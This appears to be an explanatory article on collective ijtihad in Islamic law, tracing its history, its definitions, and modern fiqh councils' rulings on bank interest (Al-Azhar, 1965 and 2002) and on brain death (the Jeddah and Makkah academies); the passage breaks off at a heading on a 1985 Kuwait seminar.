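# Collective ijtihad: how fatwa councils and fiqh academies decide questions of Islamic law

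## From single jurists to councils: terms and history

Collective ijtihad (*ijtihad jama'i* in Arabic) is the practice of deriving rulings of Islamic law through a group of jurists who consult one another and issue one answer, by unanimity or by majority. For most of Islamic history, individual scholars issued rulings in their own names. Since 1961, governments, international Muslim organisations and associations of scholars have founded standing councils and academies to practise collective ijtihad. These bodies often invite physicians, economists or other specialists to advise them. They have ruled on matters such as bank interest, organ transplants, commercial insurance and test-tube babies.

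"Islamic law" here translates *fiqh*, the law as jurists understand it and derive it from its sources. The two main sources are the Qur'an and the Sunna, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, which Muslims know through reports called hadith. Muslims hold that these sources carry God's guidance, but the conclusions jurists draw from them are human work and can be mistaken. The argument for councils is about who should do that work.

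### The basic terms

Suppose a woman's kidneys have failed and her brother offers her one of his. She is a practising Muslim and wants to know whether she may accept. Neither the Qur'an nor the hadith mentions transplants, so a jurist has to reason from texts about other things. One verse forbids believers to kill themselves or each other, and jurists infer from it that the body is a trust from God, which its holder may not endanger. Another verse praises people who put others before themselves even when they are poor. A jurist who weighs such texts, along with the medical risks, is performing *ijtihad*. The legal theorist Sayf al-Din al-Amidi (d. 1233) defined it as total effort to reach a ruling by way of probable knowledge, until the jurist feels he can do no more. Because this knowledge is only probable, a second jurist may reach a different ruling from the same texts, and neither can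 claim certainty. A well-known hadith promises two rewards to the judge who reasons his way to the right answer and one to the judge who tries and errs.

A jurist qualified to do this is a *mujtahid*. When he answers the patient's question, his answer is a *fatwa* and he is acting as a *mufti*. Al-Khurashi, a jurist of the late seventeenth century, defined a fatwa as a non-binding statement of the legal ruling, in speech or in writing. A judge's verdict, by contrast, can be enforced by a court. If the patient, who has no training in law, follows the mufti's answer without examining his proofs, she is practising *taqlid*, as nearly all lay Muslims do on nearly all questions.

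Because a mufti could not compel anyone to follow his fatwa, people followed it only if they trusted him. Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563), a leading jurist of the Hanafi school of Islamic jurisprudence, held that a mufti must be a mujtahid and reliable in his religion and private conduct. No office conferred this standing. S. M. Yusuf's *A Study of Iqbal's Views on 'Ijma'* describes how the general body of believers came to recognise a scholar by the qualities he had shown over a lifetime, without votes or certificates. A fatwa therefore carried its author's name, and a questioner who doubted it could ask somebody else.

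Egypt's rulings on organ transplants show both the older practice of fatwas by individual muftis and the newer one of council resolutions, the formal texts in which such bodies state their rulings. In April 1997 the council of the Islamic Research Academy at Al-Azhar, the historic centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, allowed a living person to donate an organ if a Muslim physician approved, the donation did not endanger the donor and it brought the recipient a greater benefit. It forbade any sale. *Collective Ijtihad* (2024), by Hossam Sabry of Al-Azhar University, is the fullest recent study in English and reproduces the resolution. To support their view, the council's members listed earlier fatwas by the muftis Hassan Mamoun in 1959, Ahmed Haridi in 1966 and Jad al-Haqq in 1979. They left out the arguments of jurists who disagreed, which Sabry attributes to lack of space.

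If every living mujtahid had agreed on the patient's question, their agreement would be *ijma'* (consensus), and most jurists would regard the matter as closed. Consensus in that strict form hardly ever happens, and jurists have disagreed even about what it is. The literalist Zahiri school accepts only the consensus of the Companions, the Muslims who knew the Prophet. Others have counted the consensus of the people of Medina, or of the influential members of the community. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085) recorded the objection that scholars lived too far apart for anyone to put a question to all of them. Said Shabbar's *Ijtihad and Renewal* (2017) quotes the Egyptian scholar Ahmad Shakir (1892–1958), who called the legal theorists' consensus "a mere illusion" and complained that jurists liked to invoke it when they were short of arguments.

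Collective ijtihad differs from ijma' in that it requires discussion but not unanimity. Scholars could in theory reach ijma' without ever meeting. Shahzadi Pakeeza, in *Collective Ijtihad*, ranks the results of collective ijtihad below ijma' and above the ijtihad of one jurist, though it is disputed whether a majority of jurists can bind anyone.

Advocates of collective ijtihad base it on *shura*, consultation. One Qur'anic verse (3:159) tells the Prophet to consult his followers, and another describes believers as people who conduct their affairs by consulting each other. The first verse came after the defeat at Uhud. The Prophet had wanted to defend Medina from inside the city, but he consulted his Companions, gave way to those who preferred to fight in the open, and lost the battle. Sabry takes the verse's timing as a sign that consultation is worthwhile even when it leads to a bad result.

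### Premodern precedents

The phrase *ijtihad jama'i* does not appear in the classical manuals of legal theory. Sabry concedes this and, like other advocates, looks for examples of the practice that did not use the name.

The favourite evidence for collective ijtihad comes from the first two caliphs, who ruled after the Prophet's death in 632. When a new case reached Abu Bakr, he looked first in the Qur'an and then in the Sunna. If he knew of no precedent, he asked whether anyone present had heard the Prophet rule on it. If no one had, he gathered the leading Companions and asked their opinions. According to Maymun ibn Mihran, an early transmitter, both he and his successor Umar ruled on the consensus or the majority view of those present.

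In the example with the highest stakes, Bilal and a considerable group of Companions wanted Umar to divide the Sawad, the conquered farmland of Iraq, among the soldiers who had won it. Ali, Uthman, Talha and Mu'adh ibn Jabal opposed them. After long deliberation Umar left the land with its inhabitants and taxed them, so that the revenue would serve later generations as well. He also called a meeting to fix the penalty for drinking wine, which the Qur'an does not specify, and settled on eighty lashes. Sabry credits the advice to Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf, who proposed the mildest of the prescribed punishments. Pakeeza credits Ali, who reasoned that drunkards slander people and should suffer the penalty for slander.

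These stories only partly support the argument. In each, a head of state took advice and then made the decision himself, on matters that were as much government as law. Umar even consulted the congregation about a necklace that the Byzantine empress had sent his wife, which he then put in the treasury. He also did not try to consult every qualified scholar. The Moroccan jurist Allal al-Fasi (1910–1974) argued that agreement among the scholars at hand must therefore be enough, since the caliphs acted on the views of the Companions around them without waiting for the many others scattered through the empire. Shabbar rejects the comparison because that small community, led by caliphs who were themselves the foremost mujtahids of their time, was very different from today's divided one. He would keep the principle of consultation but not the particular arrangements.

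Regular consultation declined after rebels killed Uthman, the third caliph, in 656. The Companions had dispersed, political divisions hardened, and scholars in different cities developed their own methods, which grew into the schools of law. There were exceptions. As governor of Medina, Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz consulted a council of ten jurists before making decisions. In Muslim Spain, Yahya ibn Yahya al-Laythi set up a council of sixteen. Abu Hanifa (d. 767), after whom the Hanafi school is named, debated cases with his students and sometimes spent more than a month with them on one question.

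Muhammad Iqbal, the Indian poet and philosopher, suspected that none of this became a permanent institution because the caliphs preferred to leave ijtihad to individuals. He thought they worried that an assembly might grow too powerful for them. Yusuf thinks instead that the scholars kept the state at a distance, for fear that official recognition would give rulers a means of controlling them. Ibn al-Muqaffa, a courtier steeped in Persian traditions of central rule, urged the caliph al-Mansur to end the jurists' conflicting judgments, but the caliph did not dare. Malik ibn Anas, founder of the Maliki school, persistently opposed the suggestion that his law book, the *Muwatta*, should become the empire's official code.

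Two later works were compiled by groups closer to a modern committee. One is the *Fatawa Alamgiriyya*, which the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb commissioned and scholars compiled in India between about 1664 and 1672. Some forty Hanafi jurists worked on it under Shaykh Nizam of Burhanpur, in four teams, each with a chief editor and ten or more assistants. They drew on at least 124 books, and where authorities conflicted they picked the opinion they judged strongest, preferring Abu Hanifa's own view to that of his students. The emperor paid for everything and had three or four pages read to him each day. His motives are disputed. Judges needed a single reference work instead of many contradictory ones. Some historians add that he had taken the throne by force and wanted the scholars' support; the chief judge reportedly refused to name him in the Friday sermon while his father was still alive. Sabry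 thinks such stories are hard to verify.

The other work is the *Mecelle*, the Ottoman civil code of 1869 to 1876. Trade with Europe had grown greatly after the Crimean War, and judges in the new state courts lacked the training to work with Hanafi law. One party in the government wanted to translate the French civil code, but Ahmed Cevdet Pasha and his allies prevailed with their proposal for a code drawn from Islamic law. Cevdet's committee wrote 1,851 numbered articles, giving one answer to each point without proofs or debate, and sent each part to the religious establishment for checking when it was finished. The members occasionally chose a weaker Hanafi opinion over the dominant one because it suited the times better. The code outlived the empire, keeping some official force in Jordan until 1977 and in Kuwait until 1980.

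Unlike the caliphs' consultations, both projects had a named panel with a division of labour and a joint text. Yet the jurists on them chose among opinions that their own school had already produced, which Sabry calls selective ijtihad. They did not face a question without precedent, such as the kidney patient's, or work across the schools. In both cases a ruler appointed the panel and put its text into the courts. The projects therefore support the idea that scholars can produce law in committee, but they provide much less evidence about whether such a committee could be independent.

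### Two modern definitions

The classical manuals did not define collective ijtihad, so twentieth-century writers wrote their own definitions. Abd al-Majid al-Sharafi, who wrote an Arabic monograph on the subject, defined it as the total effort of the majority of jurists to reach a ruling by way of probable knowledge, where they agree on that ruling, unanimously or by majority, after consulting one another. This is al-Amidi's older definition of ijtihad, with a consulting majority in place of the single jurist.

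In 1996 the sharia and law faculty of the United Arab Emirates University held a conference on collective ijtihad at al-Ain, where participants adopted a more institutional definition. They defined collective ijtihad as agreement among most of the jurists in a fiqh academy, legal body or institution "regulated by the ruler of an Islamic country". The agreement must concern a practical ruling on which no definitive text exists, and it must follow deliberation and consultation.

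| | Al-Sharafi | UAE conference, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Most jurists | Most jurists within an academy, legal body or institution |
| Consultation | Required | Required |
| Role of the ruler | None | Regulates the institution |
| Scope | Any ruling that rests on probable knowledge | Practical rulings without a definitive text |

The difference determines which bodies count. Al-Sharafi does not limit his majority to a particular body, and if he means most of the jurists alive, no council has ever qualified, since the Azhar Academy has fifty members and its counterpart in Makkah about twenty. The conference's formula avoids that problem because a majority inside one academy is easy to count, but its words about the ruler are ambiguous. If they apply to all three kinds of body, a council in Dublin or Maryland is not practising collective ijtihad, however learned its members,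 because no Muslim ruler regulates it. If they apply only to the last kind, such a council qualifies. Sabry avoids both difficulties with a looser definition that requires only a group of jurists who consult. He sets the minimum at three because most Arabic grammarians hold that a plural begins at three.

### The calls for councils

Twentieth-century advocates of standing councils differed on what form they should take. Iqbal favored parliaments, a view he set out in his lecture *The Principle of Movement in the Structure of Islam*. *Legal Status of Collective Ijtihād (Ijtihād al-Jamā‘ī) in Contemporary Era* (Sajila Kausar and Nazar, 2020) dates the lecture to 1928, when republican Turkey was remaking its institutions and Iqbal was following events there with some excitement. He called ijma' perhaps the most important legal notion in Islam and found it strange that it had rarely become a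 permanent institution. He proposed transferring the power of ijtihad from individual representatives of the schools to a Muslim legislative assembly, the only form he thought ijma' could take in modern times. Laymen with a keen insight into affairs could then contribute to legal discussion.

Iqbal recognized that most members of such an assembly would know little law and might make grave mistakes. The Persian constitution of 1906 had addressed this problem with a separate committee of religious scholars that could supervise parliament. Iqbal thought that arrangement dangerous and fit at most for temporary use in Sunni countries. He preferred to seat scholars inside the assembly, where they could guide debate, and to reform legal education.

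Yusuf thought this was hopeless and that the errors Iqbal considered possible were inevitable. He argued that a patient can describe her symptoms to a board of doctors but has no say in the prescription, and that a layman likewise should have no vote on a ruling of God's law. The analogy has a weakness, because the same reasoning would bar jurists from judging medicine, and the kidney patient's question involves both law and medicine. Most reformers after Iqbal kept his idea of a collective body but did not want it to be a parliament.

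Muhammad al-Tahir Ibn Ashur (1879–1973), the leading jurist of Tunisia, proposed an academy of the most senior scholars from all Muslim countries in a book on the purposes of Islamic law, which first appeared in 1946 according to islam.wiki. He called establishing it the least duty of the jurists of his day, and wanted its members to study the community's pressing needs and agree on solutions. The Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa proposed an international fiqh academy in a 1952 article. The scholar Muhammad Hamidullah developed the idea into a network of linked academies, one in each Muslim territory. Sabry lists similar calls by Rashid Rida, the reformist editor who died in 1935, and Mahmud Shaltut, later head of Al-Azhar.

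Advocates of these proposals worried that European codes were pushing Islamic law out of the courts. Jurists faced new questions about medicine and banking, but seminaries had trained them almost entirely in religious subjects. A scholar who does not know what a transplant involves, for example, cannot say whether it endangers the donor. Advocates also expected a group to err less often than a single scholar.

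Muhammad al-Ghazali, an Egyptian preacher and writer (not the medieval theologian of the same name), argued for collective ijtihad at a forum on Islamic thought in Algeria in 1983. He said that few individuals still had the learning and moral stature that would lead people to seek their opinions. Muslims lived in forty-seven countries, he argued, and relying on one scholar or another's reinterpretation would only deepen division and confusion. He also said that governments interfered in every part of society, which kept individuals from practising ijtihad at all. If scholars from many regions met and agreed, they would have a forum that, in Shabbar's report of the argument, "no tyrannical ruler can take away from them".

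Al-Ghazali and Yusuf disagree over this last reason. Both feared the state, but al-Ghazali reasoned that a gathering is harder to silence than a single scholar. Yusuf held that a ruler can more easily corrupt a well-defined body, even an elected one, than an unlimited number of independent scholars whom the public recognises for their own merits. The institutions that existed in 1983 gave Yusuf's view some support. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser had dissolved Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars through the 1961 law that created the Islamic Research Academy in its place. In June 1983 King Fahd of Saudi Arabia opened the founding conference of a new international academy, to which member states would appoint the jurists.

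### Founding dates

That academy, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of Muslim states. Writers date it to 1981, 1983 or 1984, and Sabry gives both 1981 and 1984. The academy's *History of the Academy* shows that each year matches a step in its founding. Heads of state decided to establish it at their summit of 25–28 January 1981, and their foreign ministers approved its statute in Niamey in August 1982. The founding conference met in Makkah on 7–9 June 1983, and the academy held its first session on 19 November 1984. The table uses the year of the decision. It likewise dates the Azhar Academy to the law of 1961, although that academy first met in 1964.

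| Body | Year |
|---|---|
| Islamic Research Academy, Al-Azhar, Cairo (the Azhar Academy) | 1961 |
| Islamic Fiqh Council, Muslim World League, Makkah (the Makkah Council) | 1977 |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, OIC, Jeddah (the Jeddah Academy) | 1981 |
| Islamic Fiqh Academy of India, New Delhi | 1988 |
| European Council for Fatwa and Research, Dublin (the European Council) | 1997 |
| Islamic Fiqh Academy of Sudan | 1998 |
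| Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America, Maryland | 2002 |

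## Al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy and the question of bank interest

Al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy has ruled twice on whether a Muslim may take interest from a bank. In 1965 it forbade all interest on loans, including the interest that banks pay on term accounts. In 2002 it allowed savers to accept a return that their bank fixes in advance. Both rulings concern *riba*, the gain on loans or exchanges that the Qur'an forbids. Jurists on both sides accept the prohibition but disagree about whether a savings account falls under it.

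### The Academy under Law 103

Law 103 of 1961, which reorganised the whole of Al-Azhar, created the Academy. Its predecessor, the Council of Senior Scholars, dated back to a 1911 law (Abdul Rahman, Abdelrahman and Mahmoud, 2020, *The Role of the Islamic Research Academy (1961-1978 AD)*). According to Egypt Independent, the government decided after the 1952 revolution to reduce Al-Azhar's role, and in 1961 it limited most of the powers of Al-Azhar's head, the Grand Imam. He became president of the new Academy, however.

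Under the law, the Academy has at most fifty members, drawn from all the Islamic schools of law. At most twenty may come from outside Egypt. A member must be at least forty, have a reputation for piety and hold a higher degree in Islamic studies. He also needs either notable publications or five years' experience in teaching, the courts, fatwa-giving or legislation. The president of the republic appointed the first members. Since then, members have elected replacements by secret ballot, and the president confirms each choice by decree.

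The Academy meets as a congress and as a council. The congress includes every member, meets for four weeks a year and cannot open unless at least a quarter of the foreign members attend. The council meets monthly and consists of the Grand Imam, the secretary-general, the full-time members and the Egyptian part-time members. Foreign part-time members can therefore vote only in the congress.

The voting rules come from the Academy's by-law of 1991, which Sabry summarises. The council may vote once a majority of its members are present. It decides by majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. Members vote aloud unless most of them prefer another method, so when the Grand Imam chairs, he normally hears how each colleague votes.

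At its first conference, in 1964, the Academy said that qualified scholars facing a new situation should first look for a suitable ruling among the existing opinions of the schools and turn to collective ijtihad only if they find none. This made choosing among existing opinions, as the *Mecelle* committee had done, the normal method and group reasoning from the sources a last resort. The Academy also set up a committee on fiqh research that year, but did not ask it for rules on conducting collective ijtihad until the seventh conference.

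### The resolution of May 1965

The congress discussed banking at its meeting in Cairo in May 1965. Eighty-five scholars attended, with representatives of thirty-five countries, according to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution on the Problem of Arrears in Islamic Financial Institutions* (2003). Since the Islamic Research Academy cannot have more than fifty members, many of those present must have been guests. No other international fiqh academy existed yet. The legal scholar Ragab Abu Melih reports in *Bank Riba between Prohibition by the Fiqh Academies and Permission by Individuals* (2017) that the members were unanimous.

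Their resolution has seven clauses. Clause 1 forbids interest on every kind of loan, whether for consumption or production. Clause 2 forbids riba in any amount, which they call the correct reading of Qur'an 3:130, a verse that tells believers not to consume riba "doubled and redoubled".

Both clauses of the Academy's 1965 ruling exclude compromises that modern jurists had proposed. The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal (2003), in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*, notes that Ma'ruf al-Dawalibi had limited the strict prohibition to consumption loans and Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri had limited it to compound interest.

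Clause 3 deals with necessity (*darura*), the principle that pressing need can make a forbidden thing temporarily permissible. The scholars held that no need or necessity can make lending at riba permissible. They added that necessity may sometimes lift the sin, but how far it applies depends on a person's own piety.

Clause 4 allows banks to charge fees for current accounts, cashing cheques, letters of credit and the domestic bills that merchants use. Clause 5 prohibits interest-based credit, interest-earning term accounts and all other lending at interest. In clause 6 the scholars postponed a decision on foreign bills until they had done more research.

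In clause 7 they acknowledged how much modern economies depend on banks, announced a search for an Islamic alternative and invited jurists, economists and financial experts to send in ideas. Sabry calls this the real meaning of collective ijtihad, because it draws on all the relevant expertise. However, the resolution mentions economists only here, where they are asked to help design a replacement for something the jurists had already condemned. The same congress was more cautious about social security, appointing a committee of jurists, economists, lawyers and sociologists to study it before anyone ruled on it.

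### Tantawi changes his mind

The Academy held this position for more than twenty years. In early 1989 Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, then Mufti of Egypt and head of the state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, still agreed with it. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy quotes a fatwa he gave that winter forbidding anyone to deposit money with banks, lend to them or borrow from them at predetermined interest.

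By late August the Middle East Economic Survey was describing the confusion in *Contradictory Fatwas on Interest Cause Confusion in Egypt* (1989), and by October Tantawi had endorsed government investment bonds and interest-bearing savings accounts. According to an *Economist* report reprinted in New Zealand's *The Press* as *Islamic loans allowed* (1989), he reasoned that many modern banking transactions benefit everyone and exploit nobody, and that the Qur'an does not object to a rate the parties agree in advance. Tantawi published the fatwa in the semi-official newspaper *Al-Ahram* and later defended his view in a book.

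The Egyptian government had reasons to welcome Tantawi's fatwa. The International Monetary Fund was pressing the government to raise domestic interest rates, and dozens of investment companies that advertised themselves as Islamic had turned out to be pyramid schemes. Most collapsed in 1988 after the government belatedly imposed controls, and thousands of small savers lost everything. Conservatives accused Tantawi of following his own opinion and the government's wishes instead of Islamic tradition. A Pakistani appeal court dismissed the fatwa as "the solitary opinion of Dr. Tantawi of Egypt".

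Abd al-Akhir Hammad, a critic of the later ruling, writes that the Academy held to its 1965 resolution as long as Jad al-Haqq was Grand Imam. Tantawi succeeded Jad al-Haqq in 1996, which also made him the Academy's president. Under him, the Academy reviewed government financial legislation. The Financial Regulatory Authority's *Islamic Research Academy Fatwa on Real Estate Financing Activity* (2009) records that the Academy found an amended law on property finance compatible with Islamic law in March 2001 and approved the regulations that September.

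### The ruling of 2002

On 22 October 2002 Hasan Abbas Zaki, chairman of the Arab Banking Corporation, wrote to Tantawi. He explained that customers gave the bank their savings to invest in its permissible dealings, and that the bank paid them profits at a rate and on dates agreed beforehand. He asked whether this was lawful and enclosed a sample form showing a deposit of 100,000 Egyptian pounds for the calendar year 2002, with a return of 10 percent and 110,000 pounds due at the end.

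Tantawi passed the letter to the Academy's council, which ruled on 31 October that the arrangement was permissible. The secretariat then drafted a fatwa with supporting arguments. The council approved that text on 28 November, four weeks after its ruling, and Tantawi signed it on 2 December.

Press reports differ on the vote count. Egyptian newspapers reported 20 to three, according to MEES's *Al-Azhar Ruling Approves Fixed Interest Banking* (2002). A BBC report, *Islamic institute blesses interest*, took its figure of 21 to one from Agence France-Presse, and other papers printed 20 to one. The fatwa, in El-Gamal's full translation, includes neither the count nor the dissenters' reasons. By contrast, when the Makkah Council banned commercial insurance in 1977, it annexed one member's opposing argument to its resolution.

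The council's reasoning depended on how it classified the contract. If the saver on the sample form is lending the bank 100,000 pounds, the extra 10,000 is interest on a loan, and the 1965 resolution forbids it. Tantawi accepted this in his book but denied that the saver is lending the money or leaving it with the bank for safekeeping. He argued that the saver appoints the bank as his agent to invest the money, and that the 10,000 pounds is the saver's profit. The council adopted this view and extended it to customers of "any other bank".

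A classical rule stood in the way of fixed returns. In the silent partnership (*mudaraba*), one partner supplies the capital and the other the work, and they divide the profit in agreed proportions. If a saver and a bank agree on half each and the bank earns 16,000 pounds with the saver's money, he receives 8,000, but if it loses 5,000, he bears the loss. Classical jurists did not let him claim a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of his capital. The council replied that no text of the Qur'an or Sunna forbids the parties to fix the profit in advance if both consent. It cited verse 4:29, which permits trade by mutual consent, and placed the question among matters that jurists judge by their benefits, unlike creed and worship, where they may not innovate.

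The practical benefits it listed were that a saver who knows his return can plan his life and that a bank's managers work harder because they keep whatever they earn above the promised rate. It also said that banks set their rates after studying markets, that gains on some transactions cover losses on others, and that the courts would settle the dispute if a bank did lose money overall.

In his book Tantawi added an argument about trust. In an "age of corruption, dishonesty and greed", he wrote, a saver with no fixed return is at the mercy of whoever invests his money, because the investor can understate the profit. Tantawi drew on articles that the Egyptian jurist Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf had published in 1951. Khallaf also argued that even if the fixed return does invalidate the partnership, the party who does the work becomes a hired worker, and what he keeps is his wage. Either way, Khallaf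 thought, both sides gain and nobody suffers harm.

### The objections

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah responded in January 2003, at a session in Doha. Its resolution, on overdue debts, does not mention the new Azhar ruling but begins with a long restatement of the case against bank interest. There the academy cited its own *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks* (1985), the Azhar congress of 1965, and Tantawi's fatwa of early 1989.

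Its main argument was about who bears the loss. An agent invests money that still belongs to the client, so the client takes any gain or loss and the agent takes a fee. A bank may use deposits as it likes but must repay them whatever happens, so the depositor is a lender and may ask for no more than he lent. This seems to be the strongest objection to the 2002 ruling, which dealt with losses by sending the parties to court. A court would still have to establish whether the bank owed the saver his capital, and if it did, the deposit was a loan.

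The Jeddah jurists also claimed that scholars of every school had agreed for centuries that partners may not fix a return in advance, and that this consensus is a proof in itself. El-Gamal finds this argument weaker than it looks because the resolution cites no text to support the consensus. The jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi did cite one, a hadith against reserving the produce of particular parts of leased land for the owner, and extended it to partnerships by analogy. At a meeting at Al-Azhar that El-Gamal attended in January 2003, two members of its faculty, Abdullah al-Najjar and Rafat Uthman, argued over whether that hadith was authentic and relevant.

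According to a critique in Gulf News, Zaki's letter did not mention agency. The council supplied that description itself, then answered one bank's query with a ruling on all banks. Hussain Hamed replied to the fatwa point by point on IslamOnline, arguing that a contract's effects decide its legal status, so a payment on top of the capital remains riba whether the parties call it profit, reward or gift. The council had also pointed out that rates change over time, with investment certificates rising from 4 percent to more than 15 and then falling back towards 10. But the sample form fixed the rate for the whole year, so the customer's return was certain from the first day.

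El-Gamal thinks both academies were inconsistent. The Azhar council approved a bank's use of savings in "permissible dealings". But conventional banks mostly lend at interest, which Tantawi himself considered riba, so by its own terms the fatwa does not cover the banks that most Egyptians use. Jurists who condemned the fatwa were meanwhile approving Islamic banks that buy a car for a customer and resell it to him on credit at a markup close to the market interest rate, or lend through a chain of resales called *tawarruq*.

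El-Gamal would apply the Azhar rule to Islamic banks instead. Investment account holders there share in losses without creditors' protection or shareholders' board seats. A fixed return would protect them better. Neither academy took up this compromise, though it would keep what he considers the sounder half of the Azhar ruling.

### What had changed since 1965

The scriptural evidence had not changed between 1965 and 2002. Khallaf's case for fixed returns was already fourteen years old when the congress met in 1965, and he drew part of it from a 1906 article by Rashid Rida, who credited Muhammad Abduh. The 2002 text does not mention the 1965 resolution or explain why the earlier congress had been wrong.

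Defenders of the ruling pointed to changed circumstances. Mufti Ali Gomaa told Asharq Al-Awsat that the pound had lost value since 1973 and that banking had changed so much that a fixed return was now lawful. Inflation may justify compensating a lender for the lost value of his money, but the council did not use that argument. The head of the Academy's secretariat said, in a press report reproduced in the blog post *"Legalizing" Riba* (2011), that jurisprudence means change and that it is illogical for it to stay frozen. The collapse of the investment companies may be better new evidence, since it showed Egyptians how badly an investor's agent could treat him. It supports Tantawi's claim that fixed returns protect savers, but it does not settle whether those returns are riba.

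A congress with foreign members and guests decided the matter in 1965, but in 2002 only twenty-odd members of the council did. Political events had kept the Academy from meeting in some years, and Egypt's Camp David agreement with Israel also affected the annual congress. In November 2002 the Pakistani jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani, answering a question about the ruling, said that the Academy no longer had very competent scholars. He had seen only press reports at that point, and his judgment of the members is hard to check. Foreign members clearly did not vote in 2002, which matters because jurists abroad rejected the ruling so widely.

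The Academy had also answered a different question from the one it considered in 1965, which was whether interest on loans is riba. In 2002 a banker asked about customers who hand over money to invest, and the council could permit that without endorsing lending at interest. According to a press summary by Dialogue Across Borders, the Mufti at the time insisted on this distinction and complained that journalists had reported permission for bank "interest" when the fatwa allowed bank "profits". Yet the account on Zaki's form is hard to distinguish from the interest-earning term accounts that clause 5 had forbidden.

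Critics focus mainly on politics. El-Gamal declines to judge anyone's motives but agrees with others that in both 1989 and 2002 the government was worried about how little Egyptians were saving. One Arabic critic, in IslamOnline's *Bank Interest and the Ruling on Depositing Money for Interest*, writes that he would respect a free ijtihad permitting interest even if he disagreed with it, and that the scholar who made it would earn a reward for trying. But he believes that the scholars who changed Dar al-Ifta's position, starting with Tantawi, began with the answer and then looked for proofs.

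The timing suggests that government appointment contributed to the change, but it cannot fully explain it. President Nasser had chosen the Academy's first members only a few years before 1965, yet they condemned the accounts that ordinary banks offered.

Tantawi's position in the Academy explains more. He had reached his conclusion by the autumn of 1989, and the council adopted it thirteen years later, after he had become its chairman. El-Gamal finds that parts of the council's fatwa seem to come word for word from Tantawi's earlier book. A majority of the council voted for the fatwa, but the reasoning was largely Tantawi's. In his title, Abu Melih likewise attributes the permission of interest to individuals, even though an academy had endorsed it.

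The ruling did not settle the matter even in Egypt. Tantawi reaffirmed it before students in 2004. In January 2015 the Salafist Call, a conservative religious movement, declared bank interest forbidden after Egyptians had bought certificates to finance the Suez Canal project (Al-Monitor, 2015). The Academy, Al-Azhar and Dar al-Ifta held that it was not forbidden. Dar al-Ifta's *Investment certificates* describes banking as a matter on which scholars disagree and tells the questioner that he may follow any scholar who permits it.

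### The return of the Council of Senior Scholars

Sabry writes that the Academy's role has diminished in recent years. He thinks Al-Azhar's officials noticed this and responded by re-establishing the Council of Senior Scholars in 2012. His account of the Academy's work presents the 1965 resolution as a model and does not discuss the 2002 ruling. Under the rules now in Law 103, the revived council has a narrower membership than the Academy.

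| | Azhar Academy | Council of Senior Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum membership | 50 | 40 |
| Minimum age | 40 | 55 |
| Schools of law | All Islamic schools | The four Sunni schools |
| Qualification | Higher degree in Islamic studies, from Al-Azhar or elsewhere | Doctorate, rank of professor, and schooling at Al-Azhar |
| Regular meetings | Council monthly, congress yearly | At least every three months |

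The Council of Senior Scholars may rule on contested religious questions, laws and social issues. It may also settle new problems that others have studied without any one opinion prevailing, and bank interest would fit that description. It can call on the Academy's committees and on outside experts, who have no vote. In 2025 Egypt passed a fatwa law that again dealt with official fatwas.

The council also elects each new Grand Imam. Its members choose three candidates from among themselves by secret ballot and then vote for one, whom the president of the republic appoints by decree. The sitting Grand Imam, Ahmed al-Tayyeb, had the power to pick the council's first members. The Grand Imam presides over both the council and the Academy.

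## The Jeddah and Makkah academies on brain death

Jurists ruling on bank interest could argue from contracts that their predecessors had analysed for centuries, but they had no such precedents for intensive care. When a patient's brain has stopped working, a condition physicians call brain death, a ventilator can keep air moving through his lungs and his heart may go on beating for days. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah (the Jeddah Academy) ruled that such a patient is dead. A year later the Islamic Fiqh Council in Makkah (the Makkah Council) ruled that doctors may switch off his ventilator, but that he is legally dead only when his heart and breathing stop.

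The question became urgent around 1980, according to Grundmann's *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (2004). Accidental deaths in the Gulf states had risen by 250 percent between 1971 and 1976 alone. Most of the victims died on the roads, and half had serious injuries to the brain stem, which controls breathing. Meanwhile, new drugs that stop the body from rejecting a transplanted organ had made these patients possible donors. Surgeons need blood to flow through an organ until they remove it, so they wanted donors whose hearts were still beating.

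### How the two academies work

Each member state of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation may appoint a jurist to the Jeddah Academy. Padela, Shanawani and Arozullah (2011), in *Medical Experts & Islamic Scholars Deliberating over Brain Death*, counted representatives from 43 of the 57 states. The Academy also admits scholars from other fields whom members and experts recommend, and it includes both Sunni and Shia jurists. Pakistan has sent Muhammad Taqi Usmani and Egypt Ali Gomaa, both of whom commented publicly on the Azhar ruling of 2002.

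The Academy's council meets in sessions of about a week. Members read research papers by jurists and specialists, question the specialists in person and debate. Sometimes the Academy holds a seminar first. In September 2024, for example, it met with the Saudi Food and Drug Authority to discuss meat grown from animal cells, and the following May the council allowed such meat on certain conditions. A majority can pass a resolution, as happened on brain death, but the Academy cannot enforce one. The Academy publishes the papers, the debate and the final text in its journal.

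The council can also postpone a decision. At Doha in May 2025 it considered twelve subjects and postponed three. One was the stunning of animals before slaughter, on which the Academy had already held a seminar in 2022, and another was the eating of insects. The third, in Resolution 259, covered a third party's payment of interest on a loan and the fees that banks charge for letters of guarantee.

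The Academy's own publications misreport some of these outcomes. In his preface to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), the secretary-general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, writes that the council issued rulings on third-party interest and guarantee fees. But in Resolution 259, printed a few pages later, members postponed both topics for further study. The Academy's *Council of the Academy Concludes its 26th Session* (2025) likewise lists stunning among the subjects of adopted resolutions. In both cases the resolution is the better evidence because it is the council's formal decision.

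The Makkah Council is smaller, with about twenty members. It belongs to the Muslim World League, which draws its formal support from individuals and associations instead of governments. The League began in 1962 as a Saudi alternative to Egyptian influence. According to Grundmann, it wanted its council to provide theological foundations for its missionary work and to answer new legal questions. The Makkah Council has not published the debate behind its ruling on brain death, so outsiders can follow the Jeddah jurists' reasoning much more closely.

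### The Kuwait seminar of 1985

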